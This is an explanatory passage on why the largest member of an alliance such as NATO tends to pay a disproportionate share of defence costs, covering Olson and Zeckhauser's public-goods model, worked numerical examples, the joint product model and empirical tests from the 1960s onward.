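# Free-riding allies and the hegemon's share of the cost of public goods

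## What is a public good, and who counts as a hegemon?

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 states in Europe and North America whose members promise to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. In 2025 the United States accounted for 52% of the members' combined gross domestic product (GDP) and 60% of their combined defence spending, according to NATO's *The Secretary General's Annual Report 2025* (2026). The United States spent about $980 billion of the $1,637 billion total. If members had split that total in proportion to their GDP, the United States would have spent roughly $850 billion, some $130 billion less.

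These numbers are estimates and have already been revised slightly. *Defence Spending* (2026), a review of NATO's July 2026 figures by the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Estonia, puts the 2025 share of the European allies and Canada (NATO's label for all members except the United States) at 40.7% in constant prices. That leaves the United States with 59.3%, so the puzzle remains.

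Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about why the largest member of a group so often pays this much, and whether it has any real choice. Economists start from the idea of a public good, and political scientists start from the idea of a hegemon.

### Public goods and free riding

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that it is impractical to stop people who have not paid from using it. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for every passer-by as well as for the household that bought it, and the passers-by leave no less light for the household.

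Deterrence can work in much the same way. Suppose Poland and its allies station enough troops in Poland that no army dares to invade from the east. Germany is then safer too, because no army can march through Poland to Berlin. Germany gets this protection whether or not it paid for any of the troops, and its benefit doesn't make Poland any less safe.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson defined a good as public if, once anyone in a group consumes it, nobody can feasibly withhold it from the others. He required only this non-excludability, not non-rivalry, though he thought most of the goods he studied were largely non-rival. Both properties matter for defence, because it can have one without the other. A brigade that guards one member's border cannot guard another's at the same time, even if the alliance would never exclude either member from its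 protection.

The word "feasibly" in Olson's definition means that exclusion need not be impossible. A street could fence off its lamp, but the fence would cost more than the light is worth. The word "group" means that the same thing can be public for some people and private for others. Olson's example is a parade, which people in tall buildings along the route can watch for free, while those who can see it only from the stands have to buy a ticket. He adds in a footnote that one country's public good, such as military spending, may be a "public bad" for another. Calling a dominant state's protection a public good therefore implies that some can enjoy it without paying, but not that everybody wants it.

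Economists call a non-rival good a club good if the supplier can exclude people who don't pay, as with an uncrowded toll road. Some military goods look similar. A state with spy satellites can send the same warning to ten allies as cheaply as to one, and can also withhold it from an eleventh. The difference between club goods and public goods matters a great deal for bargaining, because the supplier of a club good can threaten to withhold it.

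Free riding means contributing less to a shared good because others already supply it. A free rider may still contribute something, and need not be cheating anyone or breaking a promise. Olson argued that sensible, self-interested people will free ride in a large group even if every one of them wants the good. He compared them to the firms in a competitive industry, which would all gain from a higher price and could get it by jointly producing less. But a small firm that cuts output alone has no visible effect on the price and merely sells less, so no firm cuts. Similarly, a member who pays dues to a large organisation barely changes what it achieves, and would enjoy the results without paying.

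Olson argued that when one member of a large group stops paying, the burden on any other member does not noticeably rise, so nobody has a reason to react. A member therefore has no reason to keep paying for fear that others would stop too. Olson's best evidence is that states have to tax. Governments can appeal to patriotism, a common culture and the usefulness of law and order, but no major state in modern history has managed to support itself through voluntary contributions.

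Neither half of this applies neatly to an alliance. In an alliance of 32 members, some of them very big, everyone would notice if the largest stopped paying, so the reply about unnoticed payers is much weaker. Olson therefore treated small groups as a separate and messier case. He expected their members to supply some of the shared good voluntarily, though usually less than would be best for the whole group. He also found a "surprising tendency for the 'exploitation' of the great by the small", meaning that the largest member bears a share of the cost greater than its share of the benefit. He put "exploitation" in quotation marks, which is fair because his argument doesn't require the small members to force or trick the large one.

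The other half is taxation, where the problem is simpler. There is no authority above sovereign states to tax them for their common defence. If anyone is to play a role like a government's, it has to be one of the states.

### Hegemons, empires and large allies

A hegemon is a state strong enough to set and uphold the main rules among states, such as which borders no one may change by force, on what terms countries trade, and which currency they use to settle their debts. The usual modern examples are Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945.

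An empire goes further than a hegemon and governs other peoples. Britain ruled India and taxed Indians, whereas the United States cannot levy taxes in Belgium, and the Belgian parliament decides what Belgium spends on its army, whatever Washington wants. States under a hegemon can free ride because they control their own budgets. The line between hegemon and empire is not sharp, because a hegemon can press, bribe and threaten its followers until its requests begin to resemble taxation.

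A hegemon is also more than a large ally. Germany had NATO's second-largest defence budget in 2025, at about $121 billion, and Europe's largest economy, but it does not write and enforce the rules of world politics. Many writers on hegemony also include a willingness to lead in the definition, because the United States came out of the First World War with the means to lead but declined to do so.

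Olson's argument about small groups applies wherever one member is larger than the rest or wants the shared good more, whether or not that member is a hegemon. It would apply, for example, to a big landowner in a village that needs a drain. Evidence from alliances is therefore evidence about largest members, and it is evidence about hegemons only where the largest member also makes and enforces the rules.

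Defining a hegemon as a state that upholds rules also implies that it pays part of the cost of upholding them. Some historians avoid this by defining hegemony purely in economic terms, as one country's simultaneous lead in production, trade and finance. A hegemon in that sense might supply no order at all. Under the definition used here, a hegemon always supplies some order, but how much it pays compared with other states and with what it gets in return remains an open question.

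### Two ways to measure a contribution

The first measure is what a country pays as a share of its own income. For military spending, this share is called the defence burden, and income is measured by GDP (or, in older data, by gross national product, GNP). The second measure is what a country pays as a share of what the whole group pays.

The two can conflict. In a hypothetical alliance of three countries, Large is rich and far from danger, Border is small and next to the enemy, and Coast is small and well sheltered.

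| Country | Income | Defence spending | Defence burden | Share of group income | Share of group spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 83% | 83% |
| Border | 100 | 5 | 5% | 8% | 14% |
| Coast | 100 | 1 | 1% | 8% | 3% |

Large pays five-sixths of the bill and earns five-sixths of the group's income, so it pays exactly in proportion to its income. Border gives up a larger part of its income than Large does. Politicians in both countries can therefore truthfully say that their own country contributes more than the other, if Large's politicians cite its share of the bill and Border's cite the share of income it gives up.

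The ratio of a country's share of the group's spending to its share of the group's income equals the ratio of its defence burden to the group's overall burden. A ratio above 1 means that the country's share of the spending is larger than its share of the income. The ratio is 1 for Large, about 1.7 for Border and about 0.3 for Coast.

The same calculation for NATO gives the United States a ratio of about 1.15, because the annual report's estimates for 2025 put the American defence burden at 3.19% and that of the alliance as a whole at 2.77%. The United States therefore paid more than its proportionate share. Poland's burden of 4.30% gives a higher ratio, about 1.55, although its $44 billion was less than 3% of the alliance's total. Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Denmark and Norway also had higher burdens than the United States, though Norway's was only slightly higher. The United States ranked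 first by far in its share of total spending but seventh in defence burden.

Growth rates also often cause confusion. The European allies and Canada raised their core defence spending by nearly 20% in 2025, according to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026). But a growth rate depends on where a country starts, and a country that starts low can double its budget and still pay less than its share. According to the annual report's estimates, Luxembourg roughly doubled its budget that year and ended with a burden of 2.13%.

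NATO (2026) defines defence expenditure as a national government's payments for its own armed forces, those of other allies, or the alliance as a whole. This includes military pensions, research and peacekeeping, but not civil defence. Spending counts wherever the forces serve, so an American destroyer in the Pacific counts as fully as an American tank in Germany. The 60% is therefore the American share of the members' total military spending, not of the cost of defending Europe.

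It is not a membership fee either. NATO does have common funds, which pay for such things as its command structure, but they are tiny. *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts them at about €4.6 billion in 2025, or just over $5.2 billion. That is around 0.3% of the members' total defence spending. The United States pays about 14.9% of these funds under an agreed formula, well below its share of the alliance's GDP. Its share of total defence spending, which each country decides for itself, is very large.

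The hardest problem with both measures is that neither accounts for benefit. Olson's "exploitation" compares a country's share of the cost with its share of the benefit, and nobody has a direct measure of how much safety each ally receives. Using share of GDP instead assumes that Portugal and Estonia benefit equally from the alliance per dollar of income, which seems doubtful. Border in the example may well be getting a bargain at 5%. The gap between 52% and 60% is a reason to suspect that the United States pays more than its share, but it doesn't prove it.

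### Three claims and two theories

Complaints about free-riding allies usually mix three separate claims: that the hegemon pays more than its share, that its costs rise over time, and that it cannot make its allies pay.

Each could be true without the others. Suppose Large raises its spending from 30 to 33 while Coast goes from 1 to 5. Large then spends more, both in money and as a fraction of its income, but its share of the group's spending falls from 83% to 77%. Something similar seems to be happening in NATO. ICDS reports that American spending should reach about $850 billion in 2026 at constant prices, up from a 2025 figure that works out at roughly $830 billion, but that the American share should fall from 59.3% to 57.3% because the other members' budgets are growing faster.

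A hegemon might also pay too much every year, even if the cost stays steady. Or it might have the power to make its allies pay but choose not to use it, perhaps because allies who pay for their own armies are harder to lead. From outside, that choice looks the same as being unable to make them pay, so a high American share of the cost is poor evidence on its own that the United States could not have shifted the cost to others.

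"Rising costs" is also ambiguous, because a hegemon whose economy doubles can double its military budget without extra strain. The more interesting claim is that costs grow faster than the hegemon's income, or faster than its gains from the order it upholds. A dominant AI actor is a state, firm or AI system whose lead in AI gives it more power than all others can readily match. The same distinctions would apply if such an actor came to supply security or order to everyone else.

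The economic theory of alliances holds that when allies share a public good and each decides for itself what to spend, the largest tends to bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Olson began this theory in 1965 and developed it for NATO with Richard Zeckhauser in 1966. Hegemonic stability theory, which goes back to the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's 1973 book on the Great Depression, holds that an open and orderly international system needs one dominant state to supply and enforce it.

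## Why would the largest ally pay more than its share?

Olson spent the summer of 1965 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, working with a younger economist, Richard Zeckhauser. Their task, as Zeckhauser recalled in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* (2015), was to explain to America's allies why they should spend more on the common defence. They instead argued that the United States was getting about as much help as it should expect, which disappointed their superiors.

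Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, assumed that every ally pursues its own interest. In the simplest version of their model, armed forces provide only shared security, and a unit of security costs every ally the same. Each ally chooses its own spending by taking the others' spending as given, without bluffing or bargaining. The "larger" ally is the one that places the higher absolute value on security, which is usually the one with the bigger economy.

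### One ally pays for everything

Their diagram shows two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. It has no numbers, but invented ones make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose each unit of security costs 1, and G units are worth 20 ln G to Big and 10 ln G to Little, where ln is the natural logarithm. One more unit is then worth about 20/G to Big and 10/G to Little, so each unit is worth less than the one before.

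A country without allies buys security until the next unit is worth no more than it costs, and the amount it buys is its stand-alone level. Big's stand-alone level is 20, because at that point the next unit is worth 20/20 = 1, which is what it costs. Little's is 10.

Now the two form an alliance. If both kept buying as before, each would enjoy 30 units. But at 30 units another unit is worth only 0.67 to Big and 0.33 to Little, so both can save money by cutting back. Big wants to cut only until the total falls to 20. At 20 units another one is worth only 0.5 to Little, so Little keeps cutting and Big buys more to make up the difference. This continues until Big buys all 20 units and Little buys none.

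Big gets two-thirds of the benefit and pays the whole cost, which is the extreme case of what Olson called "exploitation". Little pays nothing and has twice the security it would have bought alone, but Big is no worse off than if Little did not exist.

The alliance also buys too little. At 20 units, one more would be worth 1 to Big and 0.5 to Little, a combined 1.5, but would cost only 1. The best total for the pair is 30, where the combined value of another unit (20/30 + 10/30) equals its cost. Neither country buys the extra units because each would pay their full cost and counts only its own benefit.

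### Adding income effects

This first example is too extreme because it ignores income effects. A country that has already spent a lot on defence becomes reluctant to spend more, while a country that gets its defence free has money to spare and may spend some of it on soldiers. Olson's 1965 book left these effects out of its main argument, and Olson thanked Zeckhauser in a footnote for pointing out their importance.

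Suppose Big has an income of 100, Little has an income of 95, and they have identical tastes. Each maximises 0.9 ln c + 0.1 ln G, where c is private consumption (everything the country buys other than defence). A country with these tastes and no allies spends 10% of its income on defence, so the stand-alone levels are 10 for Big and 9.5 for Little.

In an alliance each country also receives spill-in, the protection that comes from its allies' spending. Call a country's income w, its own defence spending g and its spill-in s. Its consumption is w − g and its security is g + s. Giving up a little consumption costs it 0.9/(w − g) per unit, and the extra defence brings it 0.1/(g + s) per unit. Setting the two equal gives its best reply to its ally:

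g = 0.1w − 0.9s

If the country's calculated defence spending is negative, it spends nothing. Otherwise, it cuts its own defence spending by 0.9 units for every extra unit its ally spends. Olson and Zeckhauser explain this by treating free defence as extra income. A country that receives one unit of free defence behaves as if it were one unit richer, and in this example it puts a tenth of that into security and nine-tenths into everything else.

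Big's g is therefore 10 minus 0.9 times Little's spending, and Little's is 9.5 minus 0.9 times Big's spending. Only one pair of numbers satisfies both equations.

| | Big | Little | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 95 | 195 |
| Defence spending if alone | 10 | 9.5 | – |
| Defence spending in the alliance | 7.6 | 2.6 | 10.3 |
| Defence burden in the alliance | 7.6% | 2.8% | 5.3% |
| Private consumption in the alliance | 92.4 | 92.4 | 184.7 |

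Big's income is only about 5% higher than Little's, but it spends nearly three times as much on security. They can't settle on shares proportional to income. If they split the same total that way, Big would pay 5.3 and Little 5.0. Big would still have more consumption left than Little, so it would be willing to give up 1.03 units of consumption for another unit of security, while Little would give up only 0.97. Since a unit of security costs 1 unit of consumption, Big would buy more and Little less until they were back at 7.6 and 2.6.

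The total of 10.3 is again too low, because another unit would cost 1 and be worth 1 to each country, or 2 to the pair. The efficient total is 19.5, nearly double. Both countries still gain from the alliance. Big pays 7.6 for slightly more security than it would have bought alone for 10.

Income effects keep Little contributing in this example only because it is almost as rich as Big. With Big's income at 100, Little would contribute nothing at any income of 90 or below.

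### It doesn't matter who has the money

Big and Little have equal consumption in the table because Big earns 5 more than Little and spends 5 more on defence, so its whole advantage in income goes into a good that both enjoy equally.

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved more generally that if several parties all contribute to a single public good, moving income from one to another changes neither the total supplied nor anybody's private consumption. Each contributor's private consumption depends only on prices and the total amount of the public good, so adding up everyone's budgets gives an equation that contains total income but not individual incomes. In the example each country consumes 9G, so 195 − G = 18G, and G is 195/19, or about 10.3, however they divide the 195 between them. If Big gives Little 2, Big cuts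 its defence spending by 2, Little raises its own by 2, and nothing else changes.

Warr's result doesn't require identical tastes, but everyone affected by the transfer has to be a contributor, and nobody can lose more than they were contributing. In *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed that larger transfers change who contributes, and the total then changes too. For instance, if Little gave 3 to Big, Little would stop spending on defence, because it was spending only 2.6.

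Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004), in *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash*, trace the exploitation of rich countries by poor ones to this neutrality result. With identical tastes, all contributors, including the richest, end up equally well off, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) show in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the literature that followed. Non-contributors are worse off because they are too poor to reach the same level of consumption even without paying.

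In the laboratory, the theory predicts group behavior fairly well and individual behavior less well. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, an experiment on Warr's theorem, changed the incomes of members of small groups without warning. The experiment found no effect on the groups' total contributions, as the theorem predicts, but individual members adjusted their contributions by less than predicted.

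Neutrality is partly reassuring for a hegemon, because allies that grow richer should take over part of the cost without being asked, provided that they were already contributing. Suppose that Little's income rises from 95 to 100, matching Big's. Both countries then spend 5.3, and Big's defence burden falls from 7.6% to 5.3% although its own income has not changed.

### Free riding has a ceiling

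In both examples, Big spends no more in the alliance than it would alone. It spends 20 either way in one example, and 7.6 instead of 10 in the other. The worst an ally can do is contribute nothing, which leaves Big where it would be without allies. So long as the protection is a pure public good, free riding alone cannot make the largest ally spend more than it would on its own, and therefore cannot overextend it.

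Free riding can raise the large ally's costs, but only up to what it would spend alone. If Little cut its spending from 2.6 to nothing, Big would raise its own from 7.6 to 10. If a new enemy appeared and the weight Big puts on security doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, its stand-alone level would double to 20. Its budget might then become a serious strain, but because of the new enemy rather than Little's low spending.

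The ceiling depends on two assumptions. One is that a country doesn't respond to spill-in by spending more itself. The other is that protecting an ally adds nothing to the cost of protecting oneself. Olson and Zeckhauser thought the second assumption held well for deterrence and less well for fighting, where more territory normally needs more troops. Even in fighting, they judged the extra cost of defending Belgium to be negligible once NATO was defending Germany and France. A hegemon that guarantees a remote and exposed country may well spend more than it would alone. In that case, the guarantee has created the need for more forces, and the ally's low budget only affects who pays for them.

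The model supports the complaint that the United States pays too much, if that means it pays more than a proportionate share. But the model also implies that the United States would spend more, rather than save money, if it had no allies, at least if the threat were the same without them.

### Two exceptions

Olson and Zeckhauser found two situations in which the larger ally need not pay a disproportionate share.

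One exception is all-out war, or a danger close to it. Olson and Zeckhauser called defence a "superior good" if a country would spend the whole of any extra income on it. This condition is demanding, because a country that spends 5% of its income on defence would have to raise that spending by at least 20% whenever its income rose by 1%. But a country fighting for survival may come close to meeting it. Suppose it has already cut private consumption to the lowest level its people will bear, say 60% of income. It then spends the other 40% on the war whatever its allies do, and if its allies are equally desperate, they all carry the same burden. Olson and Zeckhauser's example is Britain between 1941 and 1944, which maintained its war effort, and may have increased it, as American mobilisation strengthened the Allied side.

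The total is still too low in such a war, so long as the allies would value more forces. Only the unequal sharing disappears.

The other exception is marginal cost sharing, an agreement under which each member pays a fixed percentage of every additional unit of the shared good. If Big pays two-thirds of each unit in the first example and Little pays one-third, another unit now costs Big 0.67. Big therefore wants to keep buying until 20/G falls to 0.67, at 30 units. Little pays 0.33 per unit and also wants 30. The two agree on the efficient amount, and each pays in proportion to its benefit.

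Olson had noticed the same problem and solution in farming. A tenant who buys all the fertiliser but gives the landlord part of the crop will use too little fertiliser, unless the landlord pays the same share of its cost as he takes of the crop.

An efficient agreement can leave some members worse off, so they may not want to sign it. In the example, Big still pays 20 and now gets 30 units of security, so it gains. Little has to pay 10 for the same 30 units, two-thirds of which it used to get free, and ends up about 6 worse off on the scale that measures its benefits. Buchholz and colleagues found more generally that sharing costs in line with benefits makes everyone better off than separate decisions do if incomes are not too unequal or if the group has many members. An alliance of one very large state and a few small ones may meet neither condition.

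### The tests of the 1960s

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the model with rank correlations. They ranked the members of an organisation by economic size and again by how much they contributed relative to their resources. The correlation coefficient is 1 if the two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Group | What they correlated with economic size | Year | Coefficient | Significant at 5%? |
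|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 NATO members | Defence burden | 1964 | .490 | Yes |
| NATO, from a different source | Defence burden | 1960 | .635 | Yes |
| 97 United Nations members | Contributions relative to assessed quota | 1961 | .404 | Yes (also at 1%) |
| Aid donors | Aid as a share of national income | 1960 | .770 | Yes (also at 1%) |
| 12 aid donors | Aid as a share of GNP | 1962 | .439 | No |
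| 14 NATO members | Jointly financed infrastructure as a share of national income | 1960 | −.538 | Yes |

In the main test, the United States ranked first in both GNP ($569 billion) and defence burden (9.0%) for 1964. Britain's burden was 7.0%, France's 6.7% and Germany's 5.5%. Luxembourg ranked last on both measures, with a burden of 1.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser left out Iceland, which would have ranked fifteenth on both and strengthened the result.

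They also worried that wealth per person might explain the pattern, since NATO's larger members were often richer. It didn't seem to. When they held GNP per head constant, using a different kind of rank correlation, the coefficient was .445, against .384 without that adjustment.

However, the sample has only fourteen countries, and two of them strongly affect the result. Without Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest burden, the 1964 coefficient rises from .49 to about .73. Without the United States, it falls to about .36 and is no longer significant. The biggest ally clearly carried the biggest burden in 1964, but it is much less clear whether burdens rose with size among the other thirteen.

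The United Nations test differs slightly because members did not choose their contributions freely. A committee of experts had set a quota for each, and the test compared how well members paid. Larger countries had better payment records, although a country that fell behind risked its prestige and its membership rights, which should have encouraged small members to pay as well. Olson and Zeckhauser neither accepted nor rejected the hypothesis for foreign aid, because one of the two coefficients was not statistically significant and many donors concentrated on their own colonies or former colonies, where the benefit was partly private.

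NATO's members paid for infrastructure such as pipelines and supply depots under an agreement that fixed each country's percentage of the cost. The model implies that under this kind of marginal cost sharing, the large members should no longer have paid more than their share. In 1960 the United States earned about 63% of the fourteen members' combined national income and accounted for about 74% of their military budgets, but it paid only 37% of the infrastructure bill. Norway earned about 0.5% of the income and accounted for 0.3% of the military budgets, but it paid 2.2% of the infrastructure bill.

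Olson and Zeckhauser took this contrast as evidence for their mechanism, because the same countries behaved so differently under a different rule. It is good evidence, but cost sharing can explain only why the large members' excess disappeared, not, by itself, why the small members paid more than their share. To explain that, they added other reasons: the facilities stood in continental Europe, became the property of the host country and brought it foreign exchange, and a small state could buy some prestige cheaply by taking a larger percentage of a small bill. Those reasons might account for much of the contrast even without the cost-sharing rule.

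The distinction helps to settle a dispute of the time. In 1963 the economists Irving Kravis and Michael Davenport had concluded that there was little basis for the feeling that the United States was paying a disproportionate share of the costs of international cooperation. Olson and Zeckhauser replied that most of the organisations in that study, including the infrastructure programme, shared their costs by fixed percentages, and the model predicts no disproportionate share under that arrangement.

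### Small allies that paid anyway

The rank correlations test only the direction of the effect. The model makes a much stronger prediction, and the same NATO data refute it.

In the example with income effects, an ally pays nothing unless its income is more than 90% of the largest ally's. In 1964 Germany had NATO's second-largest economy, and its GNP was less than a sixth of America's. If every member had had the tastes in the example, the United States would have paid for everything. In fact, the other thirteen members all paid. Portugal spent 7.7% of its GNP on defence, Turkey 5.8%, and even Luxembourg 1.7%.

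The contributors did not end up with equal consumption either. After paying for defence, the United States had about $518 billion of its GNP left and Germany about $84 billion. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found the same kind of failure in charitable giving. If donors care only about the total a cause receives, the fraction of people who give should shrink towards zero as the population grows. That prediction contradicts even the broadest facts about charitable giving, and he concluded that donors must have other motives.

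Olson and Zeckhauser knew that their model was too simple and offered several reasons why small allies might pay. Military forces can bring private benefits to the country that owns them. Portugal, for example, was using its army to hold on to Angola. A small country can also get considerable conventional strength by spending the first few per cent of its income on defence, before the cost of calling up more people starts to rise. And some countries value defence more than others do, for example because they border the enemy, as Turkey did.

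Each of these is plausible, and Portugal's case is hard to explain any other way. But it is too easy to defend the theory by appealing to differences in how much countries value defence. If a small country spends a lot, one can always say it values defence highly, and if it spends little, that it doesn't. This explanation needs a measure of that value other than spending, such as distance from the enemy, and the 1966 tests did not include one. The evidence from the 1960s therefore supports a tendency for the largest ally to carry a heavier burden, but not the idea that shared protection is the only thing allies buy.

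### Why moral appeals miss the cause

Olson and Zeckhauser argued that national interest explains high American spending and low allied spending equally well. The United States spent a lot because an additional unit of security was worth a lot to it. This gave Denmark more security than it would have chosen to pay for, so it spent little itself. Olson and Zeckhauser were objecting to a common view in the 1960s that Americans were generous or their allies were irresponsible.

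They even suggested that attitudes might follow from size. Citizens of a small country have some reason to find neutralism or pacifism attractive, because they see that even large sacrifices would hardly affect the global balance. Citizens of a large country know that their efforts can be decisive, so they have reason to keep stressing the urgency of the struggle. If so, lecturing the small country about its attitudes doesn't address their underlying cause, which is the country's size.

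Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that American appeals for "fair" shares would probably fail and would also divide the alliance. They thought a change in incentives might work, such as marginal cost sharing or a union of the smaller members, which would have more reason to pay because it would be a large ally itself. They also insisted that their model did not show that the small members ought to pay more, which depends on what counts as fair. They cited a doctoral thesis by Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou, which applied the progressive scale of British income tax to the alliance. By that standard the United States paid about the right amount, the larger European members too much and the smaller ones too little.

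The claim that appeals cannot work goes further than the evidence. It follows if small allies spend only what the pure model predicts, but they clearly spent more. Half a century later, Zeckhauser himself softened the claim, accepting that the largest member could press its partners to spend more. He also thought that asking everyone to contribute would be more effective when the sums were small.

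## Which kinds of protection can be enjoyed without paying?

An army provides shared security, but it also puts down revolts, patrols coasts and helps after floods, and a country that wants these services usually has to provide them itself. Without such benefits, most of NATO's small members should have spent nothing on their armies in 1964. Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou (1967) and Todd Sandler (1977) were among the economists who added them to Olson and Zeckhauser's model. In the resulting joint product model, the same military spending yields both shared protection and benefits private to the spender.

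### Private benefits

Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, explain that military spending differs in how widely its benefits spread. Deterrence protects every ally. Forces that limit damage once a war has begun protect some allies more than others, depending on where the forces are. Some operations, such as Britain's expulsion of Argentine troops from the Falkland Islands in 1982, help only the country that carries them out.

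In the earlier example without income effects, G units of shared security were worth 20 ln G to Big Atlantis and 10 ln G to Little Atlantis. Each unit cost 1, and Big bought all 20. Suppose Little also has a smuggling problem that only its own forces will deal with, so that g units of them are worth an extra 4 ln g to Little.

Big still wants a total of 20 units, because at that total another unit is worth its cost of 1 to Big. If Little supplies g of those units, one more gives it 10/20 = 0.5 in shared security and 4/g in protection from smugglers. Little buys until these benefits add up to the cost of 1, which happens at g = 8. It now pays for 8 of the 20 units instead of none, and Big pays for the other 12.

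By these formulas, Little gets about 39% of the total benefit and pays 40% of the cost. Sandler and Murdoch expect such a match wherever excludable benefits make up a large part of the total, because a country can get those benefits only by paying for them. But the match is this close partly by luck. If the smuggling problem were twice as bad, at 8 ln g, Little would pay for 16 of the 20 units and get less than half of the benefit, and Big would be free riding on Little. Payments reliably match benefits only when private benefits dominate for every ally, so that each is in effect buying protection for itself.

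The alliance is also no safer than before, because when Little bought 8 more units on account of its smugglers, Big bought 8 fewer and saved the money. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that private benefits make an alliance's forces larger, and even that allies who distrust one another may end up better armed against the common enemy. That happens only if income effects stop Big from cutting back by the full 8, or if the private benefits are so large that Big stops buying altogether.

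### Thinning

The same conventional forces protect each stretch of border less when they have to cover a longer one, which economists call thinning. Ten brigades guarding 500 kilometres of border cover 50 kilometres each. If the alliance admits a country with another 500 kilometres of exposed border and no army, each brigade has to cover 100. A nuclear threat doesn't thin in this way. Sandler and Hartley (1999) point out in *The Political Economy of NATO* that an arsenal able to devastate an attacker can do so on behalf of sixteen allies as well as fifteen.

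A new member can also shorten the border that needs guarding. Sandler and Murdoch imagine three square countries in a row, each with four sides that cost 1 apiece to protect. They pay 12 in total if each protects itself, but as an alliance they have only 8 outer sides to protect, which saves 4. The middle country can bargain for much of that saving, because the other two share no border and would save nothing without it.

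On this reasoning, Sandler and Murdoch thought Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had little to offer NATO and were unlikely to join. All three joined in 2004, so NATO's members evidently cared about more than the cost of guarding borders.

### Did free riding fall after 1967?

The protection NATO offered in the 1950s came close to a pure public good. The alliance relied on massive retaliation, the threat to answer even a conventional Soviet attack with nuclear weapons. The United States could have destroyed much of the Soviet nuclear force in a first strike, so it could make this threat on behalf of an ally such as Belgium at little risk to itself.

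The Soviet Union then built up its nuclear forces, and by the late 1960s retaliation would have exposed the United States to heavy damage. In 1967 NATO adopted flexible response, under which it would match its reaction to the attack and escalate if necessary. Sandler and Hartley explain that this gave European members more reason to pay for conventional forces, because a war would probably begin with conventional fighting in Europe, and a country with weak forces might invite an attack on its own soil. American missiles and European tanks had become complements, meaning that each made the other more useful, and the missiles could no longer replace the tanks.

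The joint product model predicts that larger members carried heavier defence burdens before 1967 and that this pattern faded afterwards. Sandler and Murdoch collected earlier tests by van Ypersele de Strihou, Russett, Sandler and Forbes, Oneal and Elrod, and Khanna and Sandler, and added their own for 1988 to 1999.

| Study | Years | Did defence burdens rise significantly with economic size? |
|---|---|---|
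| van Ypersele de Strihou (1968) | 1955 and 1963 | Yes |
| Russett (1970) | 1950–67 | Yes, but much less strongly from 1961 |
| Sandler and Forbes (1980) | 1960–75 | Yes until 1966, then only in 1973 |
| Oneal and Elrod (1989) | Selected years, 1953–84 | Yes until 1968, then no |
| Khanna and Sandler (1996) | 1960–92 | In many years until 1966, then never |
| Sandler and Murdoch (2000) | 1988–99 | No |

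Olson and Zeckhauser found a rank correlation of .49 for 1964. Sandler and Murdoch calculated the same statistic and got .31 for 1988 and .05 for 1996, both with fifteen members, and .12 for 1999, with eighteen. None of Sandler and Murdoch's three correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The timing fits the prediction well. But with so few countries, a correlation can lose significance even when little has changed. Even the drop from .49 to .05 could easily be chance if we treat 1964 and 1996 as separate samples. The agreement among the studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they mostly cover the same countries over overlapping years.

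It is also unclear when the change should have happened. Russett's correlations were already falling markedly in 1961, six years before NATO adopted the new doctrine. The United States had been pressing for it since the early 1960s, so the allies may have expected it. But Mark Harrison, in his lecture slides *The Cold War* (2019), dates the shift to 1974, when the American defence secretary James Schlesinger announced it. If the change can date from 1961, 1967 or 1974, almost any decline will fit the theory.

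Even the early correlation may not have measured free riding. Larger countries have wider military interests and may spend more for that reason alone, an objection that *Free-riding in alliances* raises against all tests of this type. Greece and Turkey pose a similar problem among the small economies. They armed partly against each other, which lowers the correlation whatever NATO's doctrine is. Their rivalry is a good example of joint products, but flexible response didn't cause it.

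Another test compares what each ally paid with what it had to protect. Sandler and Forbes estimated each member's share of the benefit by averaging its shares of NATO's GDP, population and exposed borders. Members' shares of military spending matched their benefit shares much more closely in 1975 than in 1960. Khanna and Sandler checked every fifth year from 1965 to 1990 and found a significant mismatch only in 1985, at the height of Ronald Reagan's military build-up. Sandler and Murdoch found no significant mismatch in the 1990s. In 1990, for example, the Netherlands paid 1.47% of the members' military spending and had a benefit share of 1.54%.

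The good match in 1965 is hard for the theory to explain, because NATO had not yet given up massive retaliation. A bigger problem for judging the largest ally's share is that the test ranks the gaps between payment and benefit by size, so even an enormous gap for one country counts only as the top rank out of fifteen. By this measure the United States had 32.0% of the benefit in 1975 and paid 59.6% of the cost, according to figures that Mark Harrison takes from Sandler and Hartley. In 1980 it had 31.1% and paid 55.1%. The test found no significant mismatch in either year. This result may show that allies in general paid for roughly what they got, but it cannot establish that for the United States.

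Alliances from before 1945, which had no nuclear weapons to share, give the joint product model some independent support. Wallace Thies studied seven pairs or groups of allies from this period. According to Harrison's summary, in five of them defence mattered more than deterrence, one ally's forces could not easily replace another's, and the smaller and poorer countries tended to carry the *heavier* burdens. Germany could do little for Austria in the Balkans, for instance, so Austria had to pay for its own forces there. The two exceptions were France's alliances with Belgium and Czechoslovakia. Only Germany lay between France and Czechoslovakia, so French pressure on Germany's western border helped the Czechs directly.

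### Sums, best shots and weakest links

The examples so far assume that contributions simply add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that free riding depends heavily on this assumption.

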